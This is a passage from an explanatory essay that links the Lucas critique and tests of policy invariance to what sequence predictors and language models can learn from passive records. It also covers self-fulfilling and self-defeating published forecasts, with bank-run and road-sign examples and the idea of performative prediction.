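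Sims applied his method to the Reagan administration's economic forecast. The administration had announced a sharp break with past policy, which creates a dilemma for the method. If the public was right to doubt the break, a projection of the announced plan describes a policy that was never going to happen. If the public was wrong, the projection holds only until people find out. The timing was also unlucky for Sims, because around 1980 the Federal Reserve, under its new chairman Paul Volcker, began to respond much more strongly to inflation. Economists now treat this as the standard example of a real change of rule.

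Governments may thus most need to predict the effects of rare changes in policy rules. Sims accepted that reduced forms cannot do this, and wrote in 1980 that choosing among policy regimes requires a model of how the regime affects expectations. His defence of reduced forms applies only while a central bank keeps its existing policy regime.

### Tests of invariance

If the Lucas critique matters, equations should break when policy changes, and economists can look for the breaks. Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard supplied the vocabulary in 1983. Suppose that y is the amount of money people hold and x is the interest rate. An economist can split their joint behaviour into two parts:

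P(x, y) = P(y | x; a) × P(x; b)

The numbers in a describe how money holdings (y) vary with the interest rate (x), and those in b describe how the interest rate itself behaves, which depends partly on the central bank. Ericsson, Hendry and Mizon (1998), in *Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis*, discuss three conditions of increasing use to a policy maker. If x is weakly exogenous, an economist can estimate a efficiently without modelling x. Strong exogeneity also requires that past values of y do not help to predict x, so a forecaster can predict x first and then work out y. Super-exogeneity combines weak exogeneity with the condition that a stays the same when b changes. The relation between x and y will then hold under a new policy for x, at least if the policy is of the kind considered.

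To test for super-exogeneity, an economist finds a date at which the behaviour of x changed and checks whether a changed too. If people's money holdings depend on the interest rates they expect, a new pattern of interest rates should change the coefficients. In 1992, Carlo Favero and Hendry ran such tests on American money demand and concluded that the Lucas critique did not apply to their equation.

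Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, then collected every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's essay. They found virtually no evidence for the critique, and many studies that rejected it for particular relations. Their own example, British money demand, also provided evidence against it.

However, an economist may fail to find a break because the test is weak. In the Phillips curve example, the coefficient on last year's inflation moved from −0.25 to −0.45 when inflation became more persistent. If the economist estimates each coefficient with a standard error of 0.1, the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.14. A test with a 5% false positive rate will then miss the change about 71% of the time, and the economist will report a stable equation.

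Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, applied the super-exogeneity test to data from a simulated economy built so that the critique mattered. In samples of realistic size, the test could not detect it.

Lubik and Surico identified a further cause. They ran 20,000 simulations of a change in policy rule as large as the Federal Reserve's, each with 82 observations before the change and 61 after it. In the earlier period, the simulated central bank raised interest rates by only 0.4 points for each point of inflation. When the response is this weak, more than one set of expectations can be self-fulfilling, much as several forecasts of a bank run could each come true. The standard test detected the break in the equations for output and inflation at most 10% of the time, little better than its 5% false-alarm rate.

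The standard test failed partly because it assumes that the variance of the unexplained errors is constant. The tougher policy made the economy less volatile, cutting that variance by more than half in both equations. When Lubik and Surico corrected for this, they detected the break about five times as often, though still not reliably in the output equation. They then applied the corrected tests to real American data and found that the Lucas critique was relevant to the policy change of the early 1980s, whereas the uncorrected tests had suggested that the equations were stable.

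The simulations show that a test's failure to find a break was weak evidence that none had occurred. They cannot show how often the critique mattered in history, because the simulated people had rational expectations from the start. The correction also made less difference when Lubik and Surico simulated a milder change, between two rules that were both tough on inflation. Low power explains a missed break more easily than it explains Estrella and Fuhrer's finding that the models designed to survive a change of policy looked less stable than their rivals.

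### Modest surprises

A central bank that sets its interest rate a quarter of a point above its usual practice will probably not change what people believe about its policy, because they have seen such departures before. Eric Leeper and Tao Zha argued in 2003 that economists can credibly ignore the effect on expectations when the surprises are small enough, and they called such interventions "modest". This limits Sims's defence to small surprises, and economists can try to measure the limit by comparing a proposed surprise with the usual size of past ones.

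A policy intervention is harder to keep modest over a long period. In 1995, Sims and Zha proposed a way to simulate a different policy. In each period, the economist adds whatever surprise would move the interest rate onto the desired path, and uses the estimated effects of past surprises to work out what follows. Each surprise may look ordinary on its own. But if surprises are independent and equally likely to go up or down, the chance that eight in a row all go up is 1 in 256. Long before the eighth, people would suspect that the central bank had a new rule.

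Wang (2026), in *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, therefore recommends the method for short periods and moderate changes, and warns that it is least reliable when the surprises are large, persistent and all in one direction. Wang uses it to estimate what would have happened if American interest rates had begun to rise in November 2021 instead of February 2022. Inflation would have fallen further, especially if the tightening had also lasted longer, but the fall in economic activity would have been deeper and longer.

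Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, ran into a limit of the method. They calculated the best path for American interest rates over the eight quarters from the start of 2006, using only data available by the end of 2005. The path called for much higher rates than the Federal Reserve actually set, and for large surprises quarter after quarter. They concede that this makes it less credible that the public would be surprised each time. The "modest" assumption is thus easiest to defend when the proposed policy differs least from the existing one.

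### Building a new rule from old shocks

McKay and Wolf found a way to study larger changes in the policy rule without estimating tastes or technology. They start from the same evidence as Sims and Zha, the economy's past responses to departures from the usual policy, but also use responses to news about future policy.

Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose that a rise in costs would push inflation 2 points above normal this year and 1 point above normal next year if the central bank left its interest rate alone, as it usually has. From past episodes, an economist has learned two things:

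- A surprise one-point rise in the interest rate lowers inflation by half a point in the same year.
- News this year of a one-point rise next year lowers inflation by half a point in both years.

The economist wants to know what would happen under a new rule, which everyone understands, that raises the interest rate by 2 points for each point of excess inflation. Let s be the surprise rise this year and n the rise announced for next year. Excess inflation is then 2 − 0.5s − 0.5n this year and 1 − 0.5n next year. For interest rates to follow the new rule in both years,

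s = 2(2 − 0.5s − 0.5n)

n = 2(1 − 0.5n)

The solution is n = 1 and s = 1.5, which leaves excess inflation of 0.75 points this year and 0.5 next year.

If the economist used only surprises, as Sims and Zha did, the term with n would drop out of this year's equation. The interest rate would rise by 2 points this year, and excess inflation would be 1 point. These figures are wrong for a rule that everyone understands, because people would already be acting on next year's increase. Combining the surprise with the announcement makes the new rule hold both in people's expectations and in the interest rates that follow.

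McKay and Wolf prove that the same reasoning works over any number of periods in a broad family of linear models. Their key assumption is that policy affects private behaviour only through the current and expected future path of the policy instrument, here the interest rate. Someone who expects rates to be 1.5 points higher this year and 1 point higher next year must behave the same way whether the reason is a new rule or a one-off announcement under the old rule. Many DSGE models satisfy this assumption, including the three-equation model above, so an economist can use the method without deciding which of these models is right.

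The assumption fails when people learn something from policy besides its path. If the central bank knows more than the public, a rate rise may reveal that the bank expects trouble, and what it reveals depends on the bank's rule. McKay and Wolf give Lucas's own early work as an example of the models they have to exclude. In his account of the Phillips curve, an erratic policy changed how strongly producers responded to any given price.

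Linearity also limits the method. It suits changes in how a central bank responds to economic ups and downs, but McKay and Wolf say it is less suited to a new inflation target, which moves the level around which the economy fluctuates. Moving from 2% to 6% inflation, the mistake that made the critique famous, is such a change.

The method also needs a lot of evidence, because an economist would need a separate measured shock for each period to reproduce any rule exactly over many periods. McKay and Wolf had two well-known series of monetary policy shocks, one with a fairly brief effect on interest rates and one with a more gradual one. They chose the combination of the two that came closest to each new rule, and asked how the economy would respond under it to a shock that discouraged investment. The fit was good for several rules but poor for one that held the interest rate fixed.

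Martin Beraja's method, published in 2023, needs less evidence about news of future policy but, as McKay and Wolf explain, depends on stronger exclusion restrictions. These are assumptions that particular variables play no part in particular private decisions, such as the assumption about Brazilian weather and American coffee drinkers. Beraja's results are therefore only as reliable as the case for leaving each variable out, and almost any variable can affect a decision by changing what people expect.

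The shortage of evidence affects the advice economists give, even when they have settled the question of principle. When Kitagawa and Martinalli repeated their exercise for 2006 with announced policy instead of surprises, they could identify only three kinds of shock. The policy path calculated from the best estimates alone changed shape and even sign between the two versions. A path that allowed for uncertainty in the estimates changed less, with an initial tightening and then some easing in both versions.

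### Where the two sides meet

Sims and his critics agree that a model fitted under one policy regime can guide small changes within that regime, but that nobody should use it to choose a new regime without accounting for expectations. McKay and Wolf's method widens the range of policy changes that can be evaluated safely, and they state its limits. All of them, like Hurwicz, treat invariance as a claim about particular interventions.

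Economists can partly test a claim that a relation survives changes of policy by checking whether it survived past ones. But the samples are often too short to reveal a break, and a relation that survived one kind of change may still fail under another. The road authority could test its formula on every day that the sign malfunctioned and find it correct each time, but it could not learn from those days what drivers will do once they know that the sign always shows 90%.

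## What a sequence predictor learns from records it did not influence

When engineers publish a new predictor's forecasts, they change the policy under which a system runs, much as a central bank does when it adopts a new rule. The training data come from before that change, so they contain no examples of how people act when they read this predictor's forecasts, or after they have learned how much to trust them.

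A depositor who reads a forecast of a bank run may join the queue the next day. Over several months, depositors may also learn that the predictor often raises false alarms, and respond less to the same forecast. Lucas's argument is mainly about this slower adaptation to a rule, but the training data lack even the immediate response. Sims's defence of reduced forms doesn't help a predictor when it is first used, because nobody was using it while the data accumulated.

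The analogy with Lucas is weaker for a model trained on a large collection of text. The builders of the large economic models had a few decades of data, mostly from one country. A language model's training text describes inflation under many governments, along with the published forecasts of pollsters, rating agencies and weather services, and what people did after reading them. Like Marschak's forecaster who had seen the tax vary, a model trained on accounts of hundreds of public warnings may be able to predict the response to one more. It also doesn't have to apply the same coefficients everywhere, because it can infer from the preceding text whether a country has stable prices or hyperinflation.

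Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes the usual trade-off. Machine-learning methods search a very large set of possible relations and can predict better than classic economic models, while economists restrict the set in advance, partly to get models that carry over to new settings. Training on text from many settings may not remove the need for such restrictions, because the forecasters in those texts usually had reasons for what they wrote. A model that sees the forecasts without the reasons can learn the wrong relations from them.

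### The prize and the frog

Ortega and colleagues isolate this problem in a guessing game. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model is trained on records of many games, which show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. The model correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

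The model predicts well when it only observes the expert. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize with certainty.

Now the model plays in the expert's place. It picks a box at random, as its training suggests, and adds the choice to the record. Let θ be the box that holds the prize and a the box opened. If the model conditions on its own choice as it did on the expert's, then

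P(prize | a) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ | a) = 1

where the sum runs over the two possible values of θ. The model is certain of a prize whichever box it picked. The mistake is in P(θ | a), which treats the choice as evidence of where the prize is. That was correct for the expert, who chose box 1 because the prize was there, but the model chose blindly. Treating the choice as an intervention leaves the probabilities of θ as they were:

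P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = ½

Ortega and colleagues call the false certainty a self-delusion.

The correction depends on knowing that the prize was in place before anyone chose. Suppose instead that a stagehand waits for the choice and then slips the prize into the chosen box. The records look the same, since every player wins, but a blind choice would now win every time instead of half the time. No number of these records can show which game produced them. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) discusses a similar case with rain and slippery pavements. A statistical model that works from slipperiness to rain can fit the data as well as one that works from rain to slipperiness, but only the second correctly implies that greasing the pavement won't make it rain.

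Published forecasts can create the same ambiguity. Suppose half the banks are weak and half are sound. A newspaper's analyst, who has seen the books, prints a 60% chance of a run for each weak bank and 10% for each sound one, and runs happen at exactly those rates. Depositors might ignore the newspaper and run on weak banks more often because they hear about the bad loans. Or they might know nothing about the loans and believe whatever the newspaper prints. An archive of forecasts and runs would look the same in both cases.

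The newspaper then replaces the analyst with a predictor that has no access to the banks' books, and prints 60% as the chance of a run at a randomly chosen bank. If depositors ignore the newspaper, the true chance is 35%, the average over weak and sound banks. If they believe it, the true chance is 60%. A predictor that conditions on its own printed number assigns a 60% chance in both cases.

### Acting on one's own evidence

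Ortega and colleagues' general rule is that a model should treat its own outputs as interventions and everything from outside as observations. It can then learn from the effects of its outputs, but not from the fact that it produced them.

An example with five slot machines shows how the error builds up over repeated choices. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model imitates the expert without knowing which machine is best.

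Suppose the model happens to play machine 3. If it treats this as an expert's choice, its odds that machine 3 is the best rise sixfold, because an expert is six times as likely to play the best machine as any other given machine. A win then triples those odds, and a loss divides them by three.

| Result of playing machine 3 | Odds that it is the best, if the model counts its own choice as evidence | Odds if it treats the choice as an intervention |
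|---|---|---|
| It pays out | Multiplied by 18 | Multiplied by 3 |
| It pays nothing | Multiplied by 2 | Divided by 3 |

A model that counts its own choices as evidence therefore becomes more confident in a machine after losing on it. In one of the runs Ortega and colleagues show, such a model played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although it won only five times and machine 1 was the best. In another run, this kind of model mostly played machine 2. In all three of their runs where the model treated its choices as interventions, it tried several machines and then mostly played the best one.

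As a remedy, they propose "counterfactual teaching". During training, the model predicts what the expert will do, then samples its own choice from that prediction. The expert, who knows where the prize is, reveals what they would have done. The model is trained with log loss on the expert's choice, but the game continues from the model's own choice. Because the model's choices carry no information about the prize, it learns not to infer the prize's location from them. To predict what happens next in the world, the model trains on the actual outcome as usual.

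This method needs an expert to be available throughout training. With only an archive, the model may open box 2 in a game where the expert opened box 1, and the record doesn't show what would have happened next. Engineers can't fill in the rest from another game in which the expert opened box 2, because in that game the prize was in box 2. A larger archive has the same gap. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described learning such a policy from records alone as an open problem. Solving it would require assumptions about what the expert knew.

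The delusion disappears if the model can see everything the expert saw, because the expert's choice then gives it no new information. The delusion is small if the model's observations soon reveal the hidden facts, as a clear view of the road does for a model that imitates drivers. It may be worse for a chat assistant that reads its own earlier replies, because much of what influenced the human writers in its training data is missing from the text.

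### Accurate predictions from the wrong law

Even when no relevant information is hidden from it, a model can predict a passive system almost perfectly and still learn relations that fail on a new task.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Kepler also predicted orbits very accurately, by fitting ellipses, before Newton explained them with a law of gravity. To test whether the transformer had learned anything like Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, then searched for the formula that best matched its predictions.

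They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. Three of the formulas did not include the distance between the planet and its sun. The same search recovered the correct law with a model that had direct access to masses, positions and velocities. They concluded that the transformer had learned piecemeal rules of thumb that were good enough to predict positions.

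Experiments by Vafa and colleagues with the board game Othello suggest what such models learn instead. Models trained on lists of moves nearly always proposed legal ones. When trained further to reconstruct the board, they often produced a wrong board that allowed the same next moves as the real one. Their original training had rewarded them for predicting the next move, and they tended to treat different boards alike if both allowed the same moves.

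Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attributed Vafa and colleagues' result to the training set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins without giving the transformer any indication of which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not accumulate. They then varied how many past positions the model could see. When it saw only two, they could read the gravitational force from its internal activity almost exactly. When it saw a hundred, they could read the shape of the ellipse almost exactly, but the force less accurately.

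The model given a hundred positions also made better predictions, so an engineer who chose between the two by accuracy would keep the one that fits ellipses. Sargent's point about reduced forms applies to machine learning too. Fit to the old data does not show which relation will still hold after a change.

The reply answers only part of the original criticism. Liu and colleagues showed that the force can be decoded from the model, but Vafa and colleagues tested what a model does with a new task. They argued that decoding cannot show which of several available descriptions a model uses. Liu and colleagues speculate that their force-based model would do better in situations unlike its training data. But the sun had the same mass in all their simulations, so even that model's training data contained no evidence of how orbits would change around a heavier sun.

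### A test with artificial economies

Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, tested learned models on changes in economic policy. Few such changes have occurred, so Xu used DSGE models as artificial economies in which the correct answer is known. The smallest has 11 variables, and the largest, from the European Central Bank, has 230.

Xu trained several types of model on data simulated under one policy rule with ordinary shocks. Each model predicted the economy's next state from its current state and the next period's shocks. Xu then tested the models on the same economy with shocks five times as large and, separately, with a different policy rule.

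In the smallest economy, errors on ordinary data were about 0.004 to 0.08, measured relative to the normal variation in each variable. Under the extreme shocks, the most flexible models, transformers and a related type of network, had errors of 3.3 to 3.8, compared with about 0.25 for a simple linear model. When the government adopted higher and more persistent spending, errors ranged from 0.7 for the linear model to 2.9 for a transformer.

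Xu then trained the same types of model on the same amount of data, but simulated the data under many policies and sizes of shock. The transformer's error under the new spending policy fell from 2.9 to 0.3. In the economies where a new policy, such as a higher unemployment benefit or a new carbon tax, shifted the usual range of the variables, Xu reports that errors fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 280. A linear model's error fell about 670-fold in an economy where the government made it cheaper to start a firm.

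The failure under extreme shocks is ordinary extrapolation, as with the untested flood barrier. The flexible models failed just as badly in the 230-variable economy, where Xu used a linear approximation. The results for new policies also fit the Lucas critique less well than they may seem to. In three economies, the models trained under the old policy had errors of only about 0.16 to 0.28, and the broader training helped little or made some of them worse. In one of these economies the central bank doubled its response to inflation, which is a textbook case of the Lucas critique. Xu attributes the small errors to the policies keeping the economy within the range covered by the training data. Errors are also measured on a scale set by the old, more variable economy, so they tend to be smaller in a calmer one. The benchmark therefore seems to measure how far a policy moves the economy at least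 as much as how far it changes people's decisions.

The improvement from broader training also doesn't show that the models can handle unfamiliar kinds of policy, because the new policies in the test lay within the range that Xu had simulated for training. Xu did not compare the broader data with equally varied data from a source without economic structure, and acknowledges that simulated data are only as good as the model that generates them. Nobody has a simulator of real depositors or voters that is known to be correct.

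### When a new rule can be swapped in

Xu also states a condition under which a learned model would still predict correctly after a change of policy. Suppose the next state of a system depends on its current state, an action and a shock, and policy affects the next state only through the action. A model that has learned this relation can predict the effect of a new policy by replacing the old rule for choosing actions with the new one, which Xu calls re-composition. A model that has learned only how one state follows another under the old rule can't make this replacement.

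A reservoir shows the difference. Next month's water level is this month's level, minus what the operators release, plus rain:

next level = level − release + rain

If the operators have always released half the water, the records also fit a shorter equation:

next level = 0.5 × level + rain

Suppose the level is 100, the rain will add 20, and the operators decide to release only a quarter from now on. The longer equation gives 100 − 25 + 20 = 95, which is correct, while the shorter one still gives 70.

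As with Marschak's constant tax, a predictor cannot learn from these records which equation to use, even if they list every release, because the release was always exactly half the level.

Now suppose that farmers pump water straight from the reservoir, and pump more when they expect the operators to hold water back later. They change how much they pump as soon as they hear of the new rule, before the operators release any less. Even the longer equation, with its added term for the usual pumping, is then wrong. Xu accepts that when people look ahead, how one state leads to the next depends on the whole future rule, so re-composition also requires working out how people will behave under that rule.

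Economists can get this by solving the structural model again under the new policy. Xu concludes that there is no other way, which goes a little too far, because McKay and Wolf's method gets the same answer in a broad family of linear models from people's measured responses to news about future policy. But the method requires past announcements of the right kind, and nobody has yet made announcements about a predictor that is still in training.

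### Learning from other people's experiments

Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causation, has argued that a system that only optimises some property of observed data can learn associations but not the effects of actions. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, pointed out that data a model receives passively may still describe experiments. Someone who reads a scientific paper did not run the experiment, but can learn as much about cause and effect from the results as the scientists did.

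One experiment used artificial systems of five variables, A to E, whose causal connections changed from one episode to the next. In each episode, an expert first set every variable in turn and observed the effects, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. The learning agent learned only by imitating records of this expert. D never affected E in the training systems, even indirectly.

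Lampinen and colleagues then let the agent act on its own in systems where D was the strongest influence on E. The agent discovered this connection through experiments and used it to earn close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value so far. In a version with ten variables, a cue indicated which five mattered, and the agent learned to experiment on only those five, even for combinations it had not seen before.

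They also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. In a game described in words, it had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. Its prompt contained four worked examples, all involving just two of these properties. Chinchilla could solve cases where the third property determined the reward, but only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

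These results are consistent with those of Ortega and colleagues because the experts in the two studies knew different things. The expert in the prize game acted on information missing from the record. The expert in the five-variable systems began each episode ignorant of the connections, experimented in a routine order, and then relied on results that the agent could also see. An agent that imitates this second expert has no hidden knowledge to wrongly infer from its own choices. This is one of the safe cases that Ortega and colleagues describe.

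The agent had learned how to find out what D does to E, but it still had to run the experiment. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed in a follow-up test that observing the variables was not enough. A forecaster of bank runs could in principle use the same strategy by publishing different forecasts and watching the queues, but it would be experimenting on depositors. The strategy also doesn't help if the first published forecast has to be right.

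### What competence implies about a model

Several theorems show that if a system keeps performing well after its surroundings change, it must have learned how those surroundings work. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes near-optimal decisions after any of a large set of interventions on its environment, when told what has changed. They prove that, except in finely tuned cases, an approximate causal model of the environment can be reconstructed from the agent's decisions alone. The reconstruction is more accurate the closer the decisions are to optimal.

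One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already received some treatment. To judge risks well there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the disease and how the disease produces symptoms. Knowing which symptoms went with which outcomes on the old ward isn't enough.

The theorem also implies that if the training data fit two causal models equally well, and the models call for different decisions, no learning method can guarantee good decisions under both. Richens and Everitt note that an earlier result, the causal hierarchy theorem, shows that observational data alone are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions.

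Richens and Everitt's proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as a diagnosis that doesn't change the patient's disease, so it applies to passive systems. They expect that it can be extended, because the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose actions change the environment. The agent can pursue goals made up of many steps, and the researchers recover its model of the environment by offering it choices between goals. Suppose a lever works with some unknown probability. The agent will pull it 100 times and must first commit to one of two goals, that the lever works at most k times or that it works more than k times. A competent agent picks the likelier goal. If it switches goals when k is about 30, the lever works about 30% of the time.

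Let P be the true probability that an action leads to a particular state. If the agent can handle goals with n steps, and its chance of success is never more than a fraction δ below the best possible, then the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.075. An agent good at such long tasks must therefore have information about the environment's probabilities that is accurate to within 7.5 percentage points. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is optimal only for immediate results need not have learned these probabilities at all.

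Their theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the environment and that the probabilities never change. Depositors break both assumptions, because their opinions of a newspaper are hidden and change with its record. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the environment and sometimes choose at random, but the underlying probabilities must still stay fixed. Counting depositors' opinions as part of the state could meet this condition, but the agent would then have to know how its own forecasts change those opinions.

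All these theorems assume competence and derive knowledge from it. They don't show that training on an archive produces that competence. A high score on unseen parts of the same archive, which Vafa and colleagues' transformer had, is not the kind of competence they assume.

### What an archive can settle

In the newspaper example, the archive of forecasts and runs could not show whether depositors believed the printed numbers. But suppose the printer sometimes put 60% next to a sound bank by accident, and the newspaper corrected the error a few days later. Before the correction, 10% of these banks would suffer a run if depositors ignored the newspaper, and 60% would if they believed it. A predictor trained on enough of these cases could learn whether depositors believe the newspaper without publishing anything itself.

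Explanations in the text can also help a predictor learn what causes an outcome. In one of Lampinen and colleagues' tests, the rewarded object always stood out in colour, shape and texture at once, so agents could not tell from the rewards which property mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape when different objects stood out in different properties. The newspaper reports from which Correia, Luck and Verner identified 53 confused runs also give explanations, but a predictor that learns from them relies on the reporters having understood the cause.

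Passive training can identify how people respond to a forecast when the archive contains either forecasts that varied for reasons unrelated to the outcome or reliable accounts of why things happened. It can't when every forecast was based on the same hidden information.

Even the misprints show only how depositors respond to a number they think came from the analyst. Once they hear that the newspaper now uses a machine that has no access to the books, they may ignore its forecasts or trust them more than they trusted hers. Their response will also depend on how often the machine is right, and it has no record until the newspaper starts to print its forecasts.

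## Forecasts that remain true once announced

A newspaper that starts to print forecasts of bank runs will probably get some of them wrong. In *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting", 1928), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that published economic forecasts could not be right at all. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner summarise his argument, a forecast with enough authority and reach changes what people do, which changes the outcome and makes the forecast wrong.

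A forecast can change an outcome and still be right about the changed outcome, as the printed 20% was in the earlier example of a sloping reaction function. Two papers proved that a forecast equal to the outcome it causes exists in principle, as long as the reaction function is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied prices. In the same year, Herbert Simon studied elections, in which voters may join the predicted winner (a bandwagon effect) or rally to the predicted loser (an underdog effect).

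### Why a continuous reaction has a fixed point

On a square graph, the horizontal axis gives the forecast p, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis gives the resulting probability f(p). The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right marks the points where the two are equal.

The curve of f starts on the left side of the square, on or above the diagonal, because a probability can't be less than 0. It ends on the right side, on or below the diagonal, because a probability can't be more than 1. If f is continuous, meaning the curve can be drawn without lifting the pencil, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point f(p) = p.

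The argument holds whether the curve slopes up or down. The road sign had a correct forecast at 50%, even though displaying a higher number makes a jam less likely. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same conclusion for forecasts of several outcomes at once.

Real economies may not meet these conditions. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied public predictions in a general model of exchange under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct prediction could fail to exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it used only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg himself later claimed only that at least one correct prediction exists "in most cases" of self-defeating forecasts (*Predictability and Reflexivity*, 1986).

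### Reactions that leave nothing correct to predict

Perdomo notes that school counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of success is below a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 70%, and certain students have a 60% chance of graduating without help and a 90% chance with it. A forecast below 70% brings help and raises their true chance to 90%, while a forecast of 70% or more leaves it at 60%. The curve of f jumps over the diagonal, so no single forecast is right. If the school replaced each forecast with the previous year's graduation rate for such students, the forecast would alternate between 60% and 90% indefinitely.

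If f jumps across the diagonal, the best forecast is wrong by at most about half the jump's height, because one end of the jump is at least that close to the diagonal. Here the jump is 30 points, so the limit is about 15 points, and a forecast of 70% is wrong by only 10.

Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, argues that jumps are common. In a town with ten voters, a candidate can get 40% or 50% of the vote but not 45%. Newspapers round the numbers in polls, and readers round them further. Shoppers treat a price of $40 as much higher than $39.99. But in an electorate of millions, the gaps between possible vote shares are tiny, and so is the forecast error they cause. Rounding to a whole percentage does little harm unless people respond very strongly to small differences. A price that drives away a large share of customers at once is a more serious problem.

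People may also react in ways that nobody could have foreseen. Harel imagines a physicist who calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer hears the forecast and invents one that can. Harel concludes that a correct public forecast is impossible here because the reaction function cannot be defined. It seems more accurate to say that nobody can know the function. Any probability of impact that the physicist publishes has some chance of prompting a successful invention, so a fixed point may exist. But the physicist has no data to calculate it with. Grunberg and Modigliani had assumed that this difficulty would not arise. In a passage that Harel quotes, they argued that if private prediction is possible, then people's reaction to a public prediction must also be knowable.

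Some people may even want the forecast to fail. Suppose a government economist sets the price of wheat using a forecast of how much farmers will grow at that price. Farmers who want a higher price could grow less, losing some profit this year to discredit the economist. Harel suggests firms facing price controls may do this, but concedes it would be hard to verify because they would hide it. Grunberg and Modigliani agreed that no public forecast can be correct in such a case. They compared the situation to a game of matching coins in which one player has to show his coin first, but they doubted that such cases mattered much in practice.

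Morgenstern had described a similar contest between Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Moriarty, in which Holmes's best choice is the opposite of whatever Moriarty predicts. According to the economics blog Uneasy Money, Morgenstern reconsidered this paradox after he and the mathematician John von Neumann developed game theory, which allows Holmes and Moriarty to choose at random with suitable probabilities. This works for Holmes because he can keep the result of his random choice secret, whereas a forecaster who publishes has to reveal it before anyone else acts.

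### A bank with three correct forecasts

When a fixed point does exist, there may be others. The bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, in which forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% can each come true, uses the reaction function

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The product is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so f(p) = p at those values. The true chance of a run is lower than the printed one when p is between 0.1 and 0.6, and higher when p is between 0.6 and 0.9.

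Suppose that the newspaper forecasts runs at a large number of such banks, and each month prints the frequency it observed the month before. If it prints 50%, runs occur at 47.6% of the banks. It prints 47.6% next, and the frequency falls to 44.6%. Small differences in the first forecast can matter a great deal:

| First forecast | Forecast after 12 months | Forecast after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
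| 59% | 48% | 10% |
| 61% | 70% | 89% |

The slope of f explains this, because close to a fixed point each new forecast multiplies the remaining gap by the slope there. At 10% the slope is 0.4, so the gap shrinks by more than half each month. At 90% the slope is 0.64, so the gap shrinks more slowly. At 60% it is 1.225, so the gap grows by about a fifth each month. A forecast of 60% is as accurate as the other two, but a newspaper that corrected itself in this way would keep printing 60% only if it hit that number exactly.

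The same rule covers the road sign, where the slope is −0.8. Starting from 90%, the sign would show 18%, then 76%, then 30%, overshooting by less each time as it approached 50%. With a slope steeper than −1, the swings would get larger.

The newspaper that ends up at 10% and the one that ends up at 90% are equally accurate, with the same average squared error of 0.09, although depositors would care very much which they got. (A forecaster who picks numbers purely for their score may prefer one that is not a fixed point at all.)

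Oesterheld and colleagues still use fixed points as their standard of honesty, because readers can't draw useful conclusions from a forecast that may be far from the truth. They suggest one could use a model that reports fixed points only where there is a single fixed point and it is desirable. There is only one if the slope of f is always strictly between -1 and 1, because f would have to rise by exactly as much as p between two fixed points, for an average slope of 1. But checking this requires knowing f, and the newspaper usually doesn't.

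### Retraining a model on its own effects

A lender's model makes a separate prediction for each applicant, and applicants may change both their behaviour and the information they supply. A reaction function can't describe this because it only maps one number to another. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*, therefore replaced it with a distribution map, D(θ). θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with those parameters. Each item of data, z, contains the information the model receives about a person and the outcome that follows. The loss ℓ(z; θ) is the model's penalty on that item.

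A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it brings about:

θ_PS minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) when z comes from D(θ_PS)

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is judged on its own data:

θ_PO minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) when z comes from D(θ)

To find the stable model, the distribution stays fixed while θ varies. To find the optimal one, both change together.

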